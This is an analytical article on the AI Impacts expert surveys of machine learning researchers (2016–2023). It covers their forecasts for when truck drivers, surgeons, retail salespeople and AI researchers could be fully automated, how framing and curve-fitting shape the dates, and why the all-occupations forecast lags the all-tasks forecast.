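# The 2022 AI Impacts survey: when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated

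## What did the 2022 survey ask, and who answered?

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become replaceable first, and surgeons and AI researchers considerably later. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to take over all human occupations by 2164. This figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), in which the survey team, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analysed the 2022 answers alongside those from a repeat survey in 2023.

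The questions were part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran the 2022 survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun. Zach Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and John Salvatier analysed the data. Almost all the questions from 2016 were kept, and the survey was open from 12 June to 3 August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

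### Who answered

AI Impacts recruited participants for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) from everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It split the names at random with another group that was running its own survey, then looked for email addresses in papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys. It wrote to about 4,271 people, of whom 738 (17%) responded and 536 finished the survey.

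To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the team gave each person a random part of the questionnaire, and only a minority got the occupation questions. Grace and colleagues count 202 valid answers on when all occupations would be automatable and 461 on when machines could do every task. Both blocks are labeled "1 of 7", which puts them at the same point in the questionnaire, so a respondent probably saw only one and never had to reconcile answers to both. The 2022 results on truck drivers and surgeons therefore come from roughly 200 people, a little over a quarter of those who responded.

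### What "fully automatable" means

In the AI Impacts questionnaire, an occupation counts as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore aspects of the job in which being human is an advantage in itself, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. A respondent's forecast can shift by years depending on how they interpret each instruction.

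*Unaided* is a strict requirement that excludes both a truck that needs a remote operator to handle problems and a surgical robot whose arms a surgeon controls.

Under the definition, a machine must do the work both *better and more cheaply* than human workers. A machine that operates more precisely than any surgeon but costs twice as much doesn't qualify, and neither does a cheap driving system that crashes more often than people do. The definition doesn't specify which human workers the machine has to beat. The survey's question about folding laundry named the median clothing store employee as the standard, but the occupation questions named no standard, so one respondent could picture an average surgeon and another the best in the country.

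The questions were about *feasibility*, so respondents had to ignore licensing laws, labour contracts, customers' habits and the years it takes to replace a fleet of trucks. An occupation could be fully automatable while millions of people still worked in it, so a forecast can't be checked from employment figures alone. It is less clear how close the machine must be to existing. For the survey's narrower tasks, the team called something feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it within a year, but the occupation questions have no such time limit.

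The clause about *being human* has one example, acceptance as a jury member. That case is easy, because a court that insists on human jurors will reject a machine however good its judgment. The clause is harder to apply to surgeons and salespeople, because some patients want a person to explain the risks of an operation and some shoppers like to deal with a person. A respondent could treat that preference as an advantage of being human and ignore it, or could count reassuring the patient as part of a surgeon's job, which the machine would then have to do at least as well as a human.

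The survey also asked about two broader milestones. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definitions are nearly the same, except that FAOL refers to occupations and HLMI to tasks, yet the 2022 respondents' combined forecasts put HLMI about a century before FAOL.

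### The order of the questions

The occupation block opened with a grid that had a row for each of the four occupations and columns for three numbers. Respondents saw only job titles, with no descriptions, so they had to decide for themselves whether a truck driver's work includes loading and paperwork, or whether a surgeon's includes the consultation before the operation.

Next, respondents answered an open question by naming an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. They were reminded to consider feasibility, and they gave three numbers for this occupation too. They read the definition of full automation of labor only after this, and forecast it in the same way. Each person gave 18 numbers in total, three for each of six milestones.

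Occupations cannot all be automatable until the hardest one is, so a consistent respondent will date FAOL no earlier than the occupation they have just named. This sequence also means that people forecast FAOL just after considering a difficult job, whereas those who got the HLMI question went straight to it. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents in the occupation group could allow for a war or a collapse in research.

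### Two ways of asking for a date

The team wrote two versions of every question about timing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until an occupation would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being fully automatable. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be fully automatable within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period was 40 years, a mistake in an earlier survey that the team kept for consistency. The team randomly assigned half the respondents to each framing, and each person kept the same one throughout.

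Both versions yield three points on a person's curve of probability over time, but they produce different dates. For HLMI in 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports an even chance after 29 years among people who named years and after 46 years among people who named probabilities. The combined figure was 37 years. The 2016 survey had shown the same pattern. In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they do not know which framing is more accurate, and they give both equal weight.

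So changing only the form of the question made the predicted wait about 1.6 times as long, which is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few years between two forecasts. The framing also matters when looking up the occupation results, because the AI Impacts web page reports only the fixed-years framing, while the dates in the later paper combine both.

### From three numbers to a forecast

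To combine answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, the team turned each person's answers into a curve showing that person's probability that the milestone will have arrived within *t* years. Three points do not determine a whole curve, so the team assumed that each curve followed a gamma distribution, which covers only positive waiting times and can have a long tail towards late dates. The team then chose each curve's two parameters, shape and scale, to bring it close to the three points.

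Suppose a respondent thinks truck drivers have a 10% chance of being fully automatable in 5 years, a 50% chance in 15 years and a 90% chance in 35 years. The gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 9 years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/9) · e^(−t/9)

The fitted curve reaches 10% at 4.8 years, 50% at 15.1 years and 90% at 35.0 years, which almost exactly matches the respondent's answers. Other answers fit less closely, because a curve with two parameters cannot match every set of three points.

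The aggregate forecast is the average of these curves at each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

That year can differ from the median answer, which is the middle one when all the answers to a question are put in order. If three respondents expect a 50% chance in 20 years, in 50 years and practically never, the median answer is 50 years. The third person adds almost nothing to the average probability, so it reaches 50% only when the other two average 75%. That takes about 66 years if their curves are simple exponentials (gamma curves with shape 1). Unlike the median, the aggregate depends on how far away the sceptics' dates are. A few confident optimists can also bring forward the year when the aggregate reaches 10%.

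Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". In 2022 the team replaced such answers with the latest year anyone else had given. It also dropped incomplete answers and impossible ones, such as probabilities that fell over time, which removed about 4% of the 5,218 answers to the timing questions. Choices like these can change a result slightly. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after revising its code and data cleaning.

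The choice of curve may matter more. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The shape of the fitted curve strongly affects forecasts of far-off dates. Respondents in the fixed-years framing gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, and 2164 is 142 years after the survey. Their contribution to that date comes from the tails of gamma curves, extended well past the 50-year mark.

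### What the sample can represent

The respondents had recently published machine learning research. Forecasting when a job will be automated takes some knowledge of both what machines will be able to do and what the job involves. The team selected only for the first, so respondents didn't have to know anything about trucking, surgery or retail. AI research was the only one of the four occupations they could judge from experience. Yet in the 2023 wave, the fixed-probabilities question about AI researchers was the most skipped in the survey, and almost one in ten of those who saw it left it blank.

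The respondents were not practised forecasters either. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts in a subject have often forecast poorly and that their own respondents disagreed too widely for many of them to be close to the truth. They defend the survey by arguing that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that people who work on a technology know how fast it has moved. The first argument is weaker for the occupations than for AI itself, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. If most machine learning researchers underestimate what a salesperson does, surveying more of them will not correct the error.

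A response rate of 17% is within the usual range for large surveys of experts, but it could introduce another kind of bias. The team checked for this in the 2023 wave and found that researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and that people with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Enthusiasts do not seem to have been overrepresented, since just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But in all three waves, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so a different mix of machine learning researchers would probably have produced different dates.

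## What did respondents forecast for the four occupations, and how did this change between waves?

In 2022, respondents gave truck drivers about a 90% chance of becoming fully automatable within 50 years, retail salespeople about 80% and surgeons about 50%. These figures come from *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) by the market research firm HolonIQ, which cites the 2022 survey. AI Impacts released the anonymised answers and a chart of the fixed-years results, but its text gives no numbers for the four occupations. HolonIQ gives no figures for AI researchers, or for any of the occupations within 10 or 20 years.

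The 2016 answers are much easier to find, because AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answer to every occupation question in both framings.

| Occupation | 2022, fixed years: chance within 50 years (statistic not stated) | 2016, fixed years: chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years (median) | 2016, fixed probabilities: years to a 10% / 50% / 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
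| Truck driver | 90% | 50% / 75% / 95% | 5 / 10 / 20 |
| Retail salesperson | 80% | 30% / 60% / 91.5% | 5 / 13.5 / 20 |
| Surgeon | about 50% | 5% / 20% / 50% | 10 / 30 / 50 |
| AI researcher | no figure given | 0% / 1% / 10% | 25 / 50 / 100 |

Only the 50-year chances can be compared between 2016 and 2022, and that comparison is shaky because HolonIQ does not specify whether its percentages are medians or means. If they are medians, respondents in 2022 were a little less confident about truck drivers and clearly less confident about retail salespeople, while their view of surgeons had not changed. But a switch from medians to means could produce the same pattern even if opinions had not changed. When most answers are close to 100%, a few low ones pull the mean below the median, whereas when answers are spread evenly around 50%, the mean and median are about the same.

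Fifty years from the survey also means 2066 for the 2016 respondents and 2072 for the 2022 respondents. If respondents in both waves saw an even chance that surgeons' work could be automated within 50 years, the forecast date moved six years later.

HolonIQ misleadingly describes the surgeon result as a projection that "half of surgeries and surgeon roles may be automated". Respondents were giving the probability that machines would be able to do the whole job, not the share of the work that would be automated.

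### Why the 2016 headline dates differ from the median answers

The best-known dates from the 2016 wave are 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons, given in the abstract of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). These dates are 11, 15 and 37 years after 2016, while the median answers to the direct question were 10, 13.5 and 30 years.

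The difference arises because the headline dates are aggregate forecasts, which average the fitted curves from both framings. The paper describes its timeline as showing "median estimates", but these are medians of the averaged curve, not the middle answers that respondents gave.

For truck drivers, the median answer puts an even chance at 10 years in both framings, and the aggregate still comes out at 11. Averaging the curves gives weight to the people with very late dates, as the previous section explained. For surgeons, the 2016 wave yields three different dates for an even chance:

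- 2046, from the median answer of people who named years
- 2053, from the aggregate
- 2066, from the median answer of people who named probabilities

Comparing the 2053 figure with a median answer from a later wave could produce an apparent shift of several years in either direction, even if respondents' views had not changed.

### How much the form of the question mattered

The 2016 medians provide a measure of the framing effect without curve fitting. If the median respondent expects truck driving to have a 90% chance of being automatable after 20 years, then half the respondents think the chance will be at least 90% by that point, so the median probability at 20 years is also 90%. Means cannot be converted this way. In six cases, the median number of years given by one half of the sample matches a period that the other half was asked about.

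| Occupation | Years ahead | Median chance, people who named years | Median chance, people who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |

The two groups agreed about truck drivers at 10 years, but in every other case the people who named probabilities were more sceptical. The groups differed most at 50 years. The people who named probabilities gave surgeons about a 50% chance of being automatable by 2066, while the other group thought it almost certain. The team assigned people to the groups at random, so a real difference of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap.

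For AI researchers the effect is large enough to change the meaning of the forecast. People who named years put an even chance 50 years away. People who named probabilities gave medians of 0%, 1% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years, and never got near 50%, so their even-chance date has to come from a fitted curve. A gamma curve with shape 3 and a scale of 45 years fits well:

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/45 + (t/45)²/2) · e^(−t/45)

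Half of the sample put the chance that AI research could be automated at 0.2% in 10 years, 1.1% in 20 and 10.2% in 50, reaching 50% after about 120 years, or in about 2136. The other half of the same survey's respondents put the 50% point in 2066.

The later date also depends on the choice of curve. A Weibull curve, another standard model of waiting times, reaches 50% after 104 years when drawn through the 1% and 10% answers, while a lognormal curve through the same points takes 154 years. Both give practically 0% at 10 years, so the respondents' answers can't be used to tell which curve is best. The example is simpler than the team's procedure because it fits one curve to the medians instead of a curve to each person's answers.

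It is unclear why the framing matters so much. One guess is that people write "1%" to mean "very unlikely", and few of them work out that their answer implies a date in the next century. People who have to name a year think about the date itself, and 50 years may already feel like a very long time. AI Impacts only reports the pattern, which it also found when it tried the questions on workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

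HolonIQ's percentages come from the framing that tends to produce later dates, while the published tests of how opinion changed after 2022 use the other framing. The two sets of numbers come from different people answering different questions, so subtracting one from the other would not give a 2023 forecast.

### Regional differences in 2016

The 2016 paper also breaks the aggregate forecasts down by where respondents took their first degree. Those who took it in Asia gave an even chance that retail salespeople could be automated within 10.0 years, compared with 18.8 years for Europe and 20.2 for North America. For surgeons, the figures were 31.4 years for Asia, 46.4 for Europe and 41.0 for North America. The forecasts for truck drivers differed much less, at 10.2, 13.2 and 10.6 years respectively.

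Asian respondents gave an earlier date than North Americans for every job, as Grace and colleagues stress, but Europeans gave the earliest date for AI researchers. The aggregate forecast for that job was 80.0 years in Europe, 109.0 in Asia and 123.6 in North America. Even 80 years is far longer than the median answer of 50 years that people gave when asked for a date.

These regional groups were small. In 2016, only 97 people answered the question about automating all occupations, which came at the end of the same block, so a regional figure may be based on a few dozen answers or fewer. The 0.4-year gap between Asia and North America for truck drivers is negligible. The retail gap is more interesting because one group expected automation to take twice as long as the other did. Respondents may have pictured different kinds of shop, or different amounts of conversation with customers, but the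 survey had no question about this.

### From 2022 to 2023

The next wave took place in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Almost all its questions were identical to those in the earlier waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace and colleagues used trimmed means to compare the 2022 and 2023 answers from respondents who gave years. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers before averaging the rest, so a few people who wrote "never" can't dominate the result.

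| Occupation | Change from 2022 to 2023 in years until a 50% chance (trimmed means, fixed probabilities) | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 0.1 longer | 2.7 longer to 2.4 shorter | .91 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 shorter | 1.0 to 5.9 shorter | .006 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 shorter | 0.3 to 11.6 shorter | .04 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 shorter | 8.6 to 35.1 shorter | .007 |

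The forecast wait until AI researchers could be automated fell by about two decades in a little over a year. The interval for this reduction is wide, but its lower end is still more than eight years. Of the three reductions, the one for surgeons has the weakest evidence, because its interval only just excludes zero and the team ran 39 such tests. If nothing had changed, about two of those tests would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance.

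The forecast number of years until truck drivers could be automated did not detectably change between waves. Since the 2023 respondents started counting more than a year later, an unchanged wait means the expected date moved later by about that much.

A change in who took part probably does not explain the reductions. The 2023 wave added four publication venues to the original two, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar even-chance forecasts for all four jobs. The largest difference was 0.4 years, for AI researcher.

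The aggregate forecasts, which include both framings, moved earlier for all four occupations in 2023. The truck driver result can differ from the test because the aggregate also includes the people who named probabilities and leaves nobody out of the average. Grace and colleagues plot the aggregate years without printing the figures, but their chart lists the milestones by size of change. AI researcher comes between the automation of all occupations, which moved by 48 years, and machines doing every task, which moved by 13, so its date moved by between 13 and 48 years. Surgeon comes below both of those milestones, so its date moved by less than 13 years.

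A second chart lists the 2023 forecasts from earliest to latest, which gives a rough idea of the dates. Truck driver falls between two tasks that Grace and colleagues put 12 years away in the preprint: working out the equations that govern a virtual world, and replicating a machine learning paper. This suggests an even chance that truck drivers could be automated by around 2035. The 2016 aggregate was 2027. Although seven years had passed, the expected wait went from 11 years to about 12.

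In the 2023 list, retail salespeople come just before truck drivers, the reverse of their order in 2016. The date for retail salespeople must be after 2031, the 2016 forecast, since the team reports that the forecast moved later. It must also be no later than about 2035. Respondents expected a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to be solved in 27 years, or 2050. They expected surgeons to be automated after that, and AI researchers later still. Compared with 2016, respondents expected automation to come later for the three jobs outside their own field and sooner for AI researchers.

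### What the ranking suggests

In both 2016 framings and in the 2023 aggregate, respondents expected surgeons to be automated well after truck drivers and retail salespeople, and AI researchers last. The AI Impacts questionnaire did not ask for reasons for each job. It had only an optional box at the end of the block where respondents could say which considerations had mattered, so any account of what they thought was hard to automate is inferred from the order.

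Unlike the other three occupations, AI research consists largely of deciding what to try next without a fixed procedure, and respondents seem to have regarded this as the hardest thing to automate. They expected machines to replace surgeons before AI researchers, even though surgery requires far finer control of the hands, so manual skill can't have been the main obstacle they had in mind. The potential harm from mistakes doesn't explain the order either, since a truck driver's error can kill people, while a failed machine learning experiment usually wastes time and computing power.

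The forecasts for narrower tasks partly support this reading. In 2023, respondents gave an even chance that within 19 years a machine could take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference. They expected the AI researcher's job to be automated considerably later. They may have thought that choosing research questions is harder than writing papers. But the occupation question also set a stricter standard than the paper-writing task, which only had to be feasible for a leading lab.

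A less flattering explanation is that people see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other jobs, and AI research was the only one of the four jobs that respondents had experience of. In 2023, computing and mathematics was also the most common category when respondents named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Asking surgeons and retail salespeople the same four questions would test this explanation. If each group placed its own job last, the ranking would reflect respondents' familiarity with their own work more than differences between the jobs.

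The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit either explanation. The forecasts for research and sales moved while the one for truck driving did not, and the new language models could write code and hold a conversation, which matters more for research and sales than for driving. Respondents were also using these models in their own work by then, so they had first-hand evidence about AI research that they lacked about trucking. Surgery is harder to explain, since language models can't perform operations, but there is little evidence that its forecast moved.

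## Why was the automation of all occupations forecast so much later than the automation of all tasks?

In the 2022 wave, the aggregate forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2060 and every job by 2164. A similar gap appears in all three waves, as Grace and colleagues report:

| Wave | HLMI: year of 10% / 50% chance | HLMI answers | FAOL: year of 10% / 50% chance | FAOL answers | Gap at 50% |
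|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 / 2061 | 259 | 2036 / 2138 | 97 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 / 2060 | 461 | 2050 / 2164 | 202 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 / 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 / 2116 | 774 | 69 years |

The 2016 counts include all answers, before any data cleaning. The dates given a 10% chance are only 10 to 21 years apart, so most of the gap appears at higher probabilities. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is also much less stable than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13.

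When AI Impacts published results from the 2022 survey that August, it gave only the HLMI date. It had not yet analysed the FAOL answers, and it warned that the HLMI date was probably earlier than an overall estimate would be. The FAOL date, 2164, came out in January 2024 with the paper on the 2023 survey. Even then, few articles repeated it. Of the 20 articles citing the paper that Adamczewski checked, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

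### Waiting for the slowest job

FAOL should come later than the automation of any typical job, because it has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose three jobs each have an even chance of being automatable within 40 years, with the same chance of a breakthrough every year and no connection between them. The chance that all three are automatable after 40 years is only 12.5%. It reaches 50% when

(1 − 2^(−t/40))³ = 1/2

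which gives t ≈ 91 years. Real jobs are connected, since the same advance in AI could automate several at once, and this shortens the wait. If all three jobs depended on a single breakthrough, the answer would be 40 years again. A respondent can therefore expect AI researchers to be automatable in 50 years and all jobs in 90 without any contradiction.

This doesn't explain why FAOL comes after HLMI, because HLMI has to wait for the slowest *task*. If doing every task includes doing every job, then for any date t

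P(HLMI by t) ≤ P(FAOL by t)

The survey's curves show the reverse order, with FAOL later than HLMI. When Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results with the original method, the chance of FAOL reached 20% in 2051, four years after the chance of HLMI reached 50%.

The wording of the questions makes the gap between the forecasts stranger. AI Impacts (2022) defines FAOL in terms of machines that "could be built to carry out the task". "The task" here is the occupation itself, so the team was treating a job as one large task. The FAOL condition should also be easier to meet, since it requires only that machines *could be built* to do the work, while HLMI requires that machines *can* do it.

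Another part of the survey also conflicts with a gap of a century. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years. The median answer in 2022 was 60%. FAOL requires less, since machines only have to be better and cheaper than humans, not vastly so. When a question mentioned both milestones, the typical respondent thought 30 years would probably be enough.

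### Do the 2016 answers fit together?

The 2016 medians allow a closer check because AI Impacts published them for every question, including the one about an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

| Milestone | Median years to a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Median chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 / 40 / 100 | 1% / 10% / 30% (last figure is for 40 years) |
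| An occupation among the last to be automated | 50 / 100 / 200 | 0% / 0% / 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 / 90 / 200 | 0% / 0.01% / 3% |

The forecast for HLMI was 40 years, ten years sooner than the forecast for the AI researcher's job, even though HLMI would include the ability to do AI research. This difference could easily be chance, because different people answered the two questions and the occupation group was small. Only 97 people gave a FAOL forecast across the two framings, so each median comes from about 50 people, most of whom probably gave round numbers. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 50-year difference between HLMI and FAOL, especially since two later, larger surveys also found a large gap.

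The other conflict is within a single group. Respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and their median forecast for it was 100 years. Their median for all occupations (FAOL) was 90 years, even though all occupations can't be automated before any one of them is. If the same people answered both questions, at least one of them contradicted themselves. But one such person in the middle of the ranking would be enough to produce these medians, and some people may have skipped one of the questions. The dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of automation are the same for both questions. Most people in this group may well have been consistent, so the medians are not evidence of widespread confusion about what FAOL means.

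### Thinking about specific jobs

Katja Grace wrote on AI Impacts' 2016 results page that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 0.01% for full automation of labor (FAOL).

One possible explanation is that people who have to name a job that is very hard to automate then use it as their standard for "all occupations". The "every task" question has no such prompt, so people may picture an ordinary range of tasks without looking for the hardest.

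The FAOL answers seem to follow the answers about the last occupation. Their medians were nearly the same in 2016, and the two moved together later. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who named years, again using trimmed means. The forecast time to a 50% chance fell by 31.7 years for the last occupation and 37.5 years for FAOL, but only 12.5 years for HLMI. The first two estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of roughly 5 to 59 years and 13 to 62 years.

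A simpler version of the idea is that respondents added some years for each new question to keep their answers in a sensible order. The medians for the four named jobs don't fit this well. In the order the team lists them, they are 10 years for truck driver, 30 for surgeon, 13.5 for retail salesperson and 50 for AI researcher, so respondents were willing to give an earlier date when they thought a job was easier to automate. Adding years this way could still have affected the last steps, where each milestone should be later than the one before.

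The survey also provided a third way to estimate when AI would reach human level. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues projected those rates forward and got a median of 19 years in the 2023 data, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But a median across many research areas doesn't show when the slowest one would reach human level either.

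I think this is the best-supported explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. In 2016 the FAOL question always came after the occupation questions, and the later waves kept that order. A test could ask one random group the FAOL question without any occupation questions before it, and another the HLMI question after the full list of occupations. If the occupation questions cause the gap, the FAOL forecasts should move earlier, towards 2060, and the HLMI forecasts later, towards 2164.

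### What counts as a task

Grace and colleagues suggest, based on their experience testing the questions, that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". For those people, a machine that could do all mental work but no physical work would meet the definition for tasks (HLMI) but not the one for occupations (FAOL).

The answers about the last occupation count against this. In 2023, the team sorted the jobs that respondents named into standard categories, and the five most common were:

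- computing and mathematics (91 answers)
- life, physical and social science (77)
- healthcare practitioners and technical healthcare jobs (56)
- management (49)
- arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39)

This is mostly desk or laboratory work, apart from healthcare and some arts and sports jobs. If robotics were the main obstacle, builders, plumbers and repair workers should be near the top. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, which is far sooner than 93 years.

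More plausibly, people read "task" as something small and well defined. A job also includes deciding what needs doing, fitting the pieces together and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. On this reading, machines could beat a scientist at every step of a study and still be unable to run a laboratory. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the 2016 results, arguing that the occupation "math researcher" should be automated later than the narrow task of doing mathematical research.

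Respondents may not have read "every task" strictly. Logically, the phrase includes coordinating the steps, since that is a task too. But the 2023 aggregate forecast put an even chance of HLMI in 2047, three years before an even chance of AI solving a famous open mathematical problem. This suggests that many people took "every task" to mean something like "tasks in general", although mostly different people answered these two questions as well, and it is debatable whether human workers can solve such a problem.

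### Adoption and disruption

The phrase "full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy in which nobody works. Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have forecast when that would happen, even though the instructions told them to consider only feasibility.

In the 2016 survey, respondents put the automation of the last occupation a century away even before they read the definition of full automation of labor (FAOL). Their median of 10 years for truck drivers also doesn't look like a forecast of adoption, since replacing the world's trucks would take longer.

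Slow adoption also doesn't easily explain such a long delay. By definition, the machines would do the work better and more cheaply than people. A company that automated everything except its chief executive would have to wait for a human to make each decision, and it could lose business to a fully automated competitor. Laws and a preference for human contact could protect some jobs for a long time, but they would have to delay full automation by 70 to 100 years to produce the gap in the survey.

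A different explanation relies on the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, which only the HLMI group received. It is possible to work out how much disruption the FAOL group would have had to expect. In the 2023 data, FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, while HLMI without disruption has at least 50%. Let q be the chance that science escapes major disruption until then. If HLMI implies FAOL,

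20% ≥ q × 50%

so q is at most 40%. The average respondent would have had to expect at least a 60% chance of a major disruption to science within 28 years. The survey had no question about this, but it would be a remarkably gloomy view for a group of working scientists, and one that they would have had to apply after noticing that an instruction was missing. Disruption may account for a few years of the gap, but I doubt it accounts for much more.

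### How much comes from the fitted curves

The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations could come from the curve fitting, because both dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) from the later waves are more than 90 years after the survey, while the fixed-years questions covered only 50 years.

Adamczewski gives the raw 2023 answers, and the gap is there before any curves are fitted. Among people who named years, the median wait for an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among people who named probabilities, the median chance was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50 years. The 50-year gap among people who named years is the same as in 2016, while the gap in the aggregates was 69 years in 2023 and 77 years in 2016. So processing the answers and combining the two framings widen the gap but don't create it.

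Adamczewski also examined which steps of the processing matter. Some of the gamma curves fit badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, and also tried other standard families. These changes made surprisingly little difference to the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

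The method of averaging matters much more. The survey team takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski takes the median. The two can differ widely because opinion on FAOL is so divided. For 2080 and 2100, one cluster of respondents is near 0% and another is near 100%. Suppose three people give a milestone a 95% chance by some date and two give it 5%. The mean is 59% and the median is 95%. If one of the three switches to 5%, the mean falls to 41% and the median to 5%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority is, but in a divided group it can change sharply when a few people change their minds.

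Under the original method, strong sceptics' answers keep the combined probability of FAOL so low that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843, which is clearly not a useful forecast. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years, but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

The most controversial step is to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, as two versions of one question. With median averaging and flexible curves, the median expert then gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Experts still disagree very widely, with the middle half of the pooled responses running from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

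Adamczewski argues that one headline number will circulate whatever the team does, and that publishing two lets people choose the one they like. The team already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. I think pooling is a reasonable way to stop people from quoting HLMI alone. But the pooled date, 2073, falls between two sets of answers that are far apart, and it describes neither event if the two groups took "every task" and "every occupation" to mean different things.

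### Does the gap discredit the forecasts?

Some critics argue that the forecasts deserve little weight, because people who expect machines to do every task a century before they can do every job can't have thought carefully. No participant gave both forecasts, since AI Impacts asked some about tasks (HLMI) and others about occupations (FAOL). But the team assigned them at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. Grace and colleagues accept much of the criticism, writing that if small changes in wording have large effects, even the combined answer to a question is not an accurate guide.

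Something in the questions biases the answers toward a later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a larger sample won't remove that bias. The respondents were uncertain, which is the usual explanation for the gap. In the raw 2023 answers from people who named years, the middle 70% put a 50% chance of FAOL anywhere from 20 to 200 years away, and of HLMI from 7 to 50. But uncertainty alone should produce errors in both directions, and FAOL came out later every time.

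Outside forecasts don't settle which date is better. Grace and colleagues list several judgement-based forecasts with median years between 2031 and 2060, close to the survey's results for all tasks (HLMI) and much earlier than those for all occupations (FAOL). But these forecasts were about general or "transformative" AI, which people can forecast without looking for the hardest job to automate. The HLMI question has the same weakness, which could explain why the dates are similar.

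The critics are right that neither 2060 nor 2164 can serve as the date when researchers expected machines to match people at everything. Their objection is weaker for the truck driver and retail salesperson forecasts, because each concerns a single familiar job and most of the dates fall within the period the survey asked about. Comparisons between survey waves are also safer than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed almost the same. Both the HLMI and FAOL forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

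## How do the four forecasts look in December 2026?

In December 2026, machines still can't fully do any of the four jobs. Automation of truck driving is behind what respondents expected in 2016, while automation of AI research has moved faster than respondents expected in any wave of the survey.

### What would count as being right

Only one of the forecast dates has arrived. In 2016, the median respondent gave truck drivers a 50% chance of being automatable within 10 years, or by 2026. The aggregate forecast from that survey falls in 2027, and nobody can score the 10-year probabilities from the 2022 survey until 2032.

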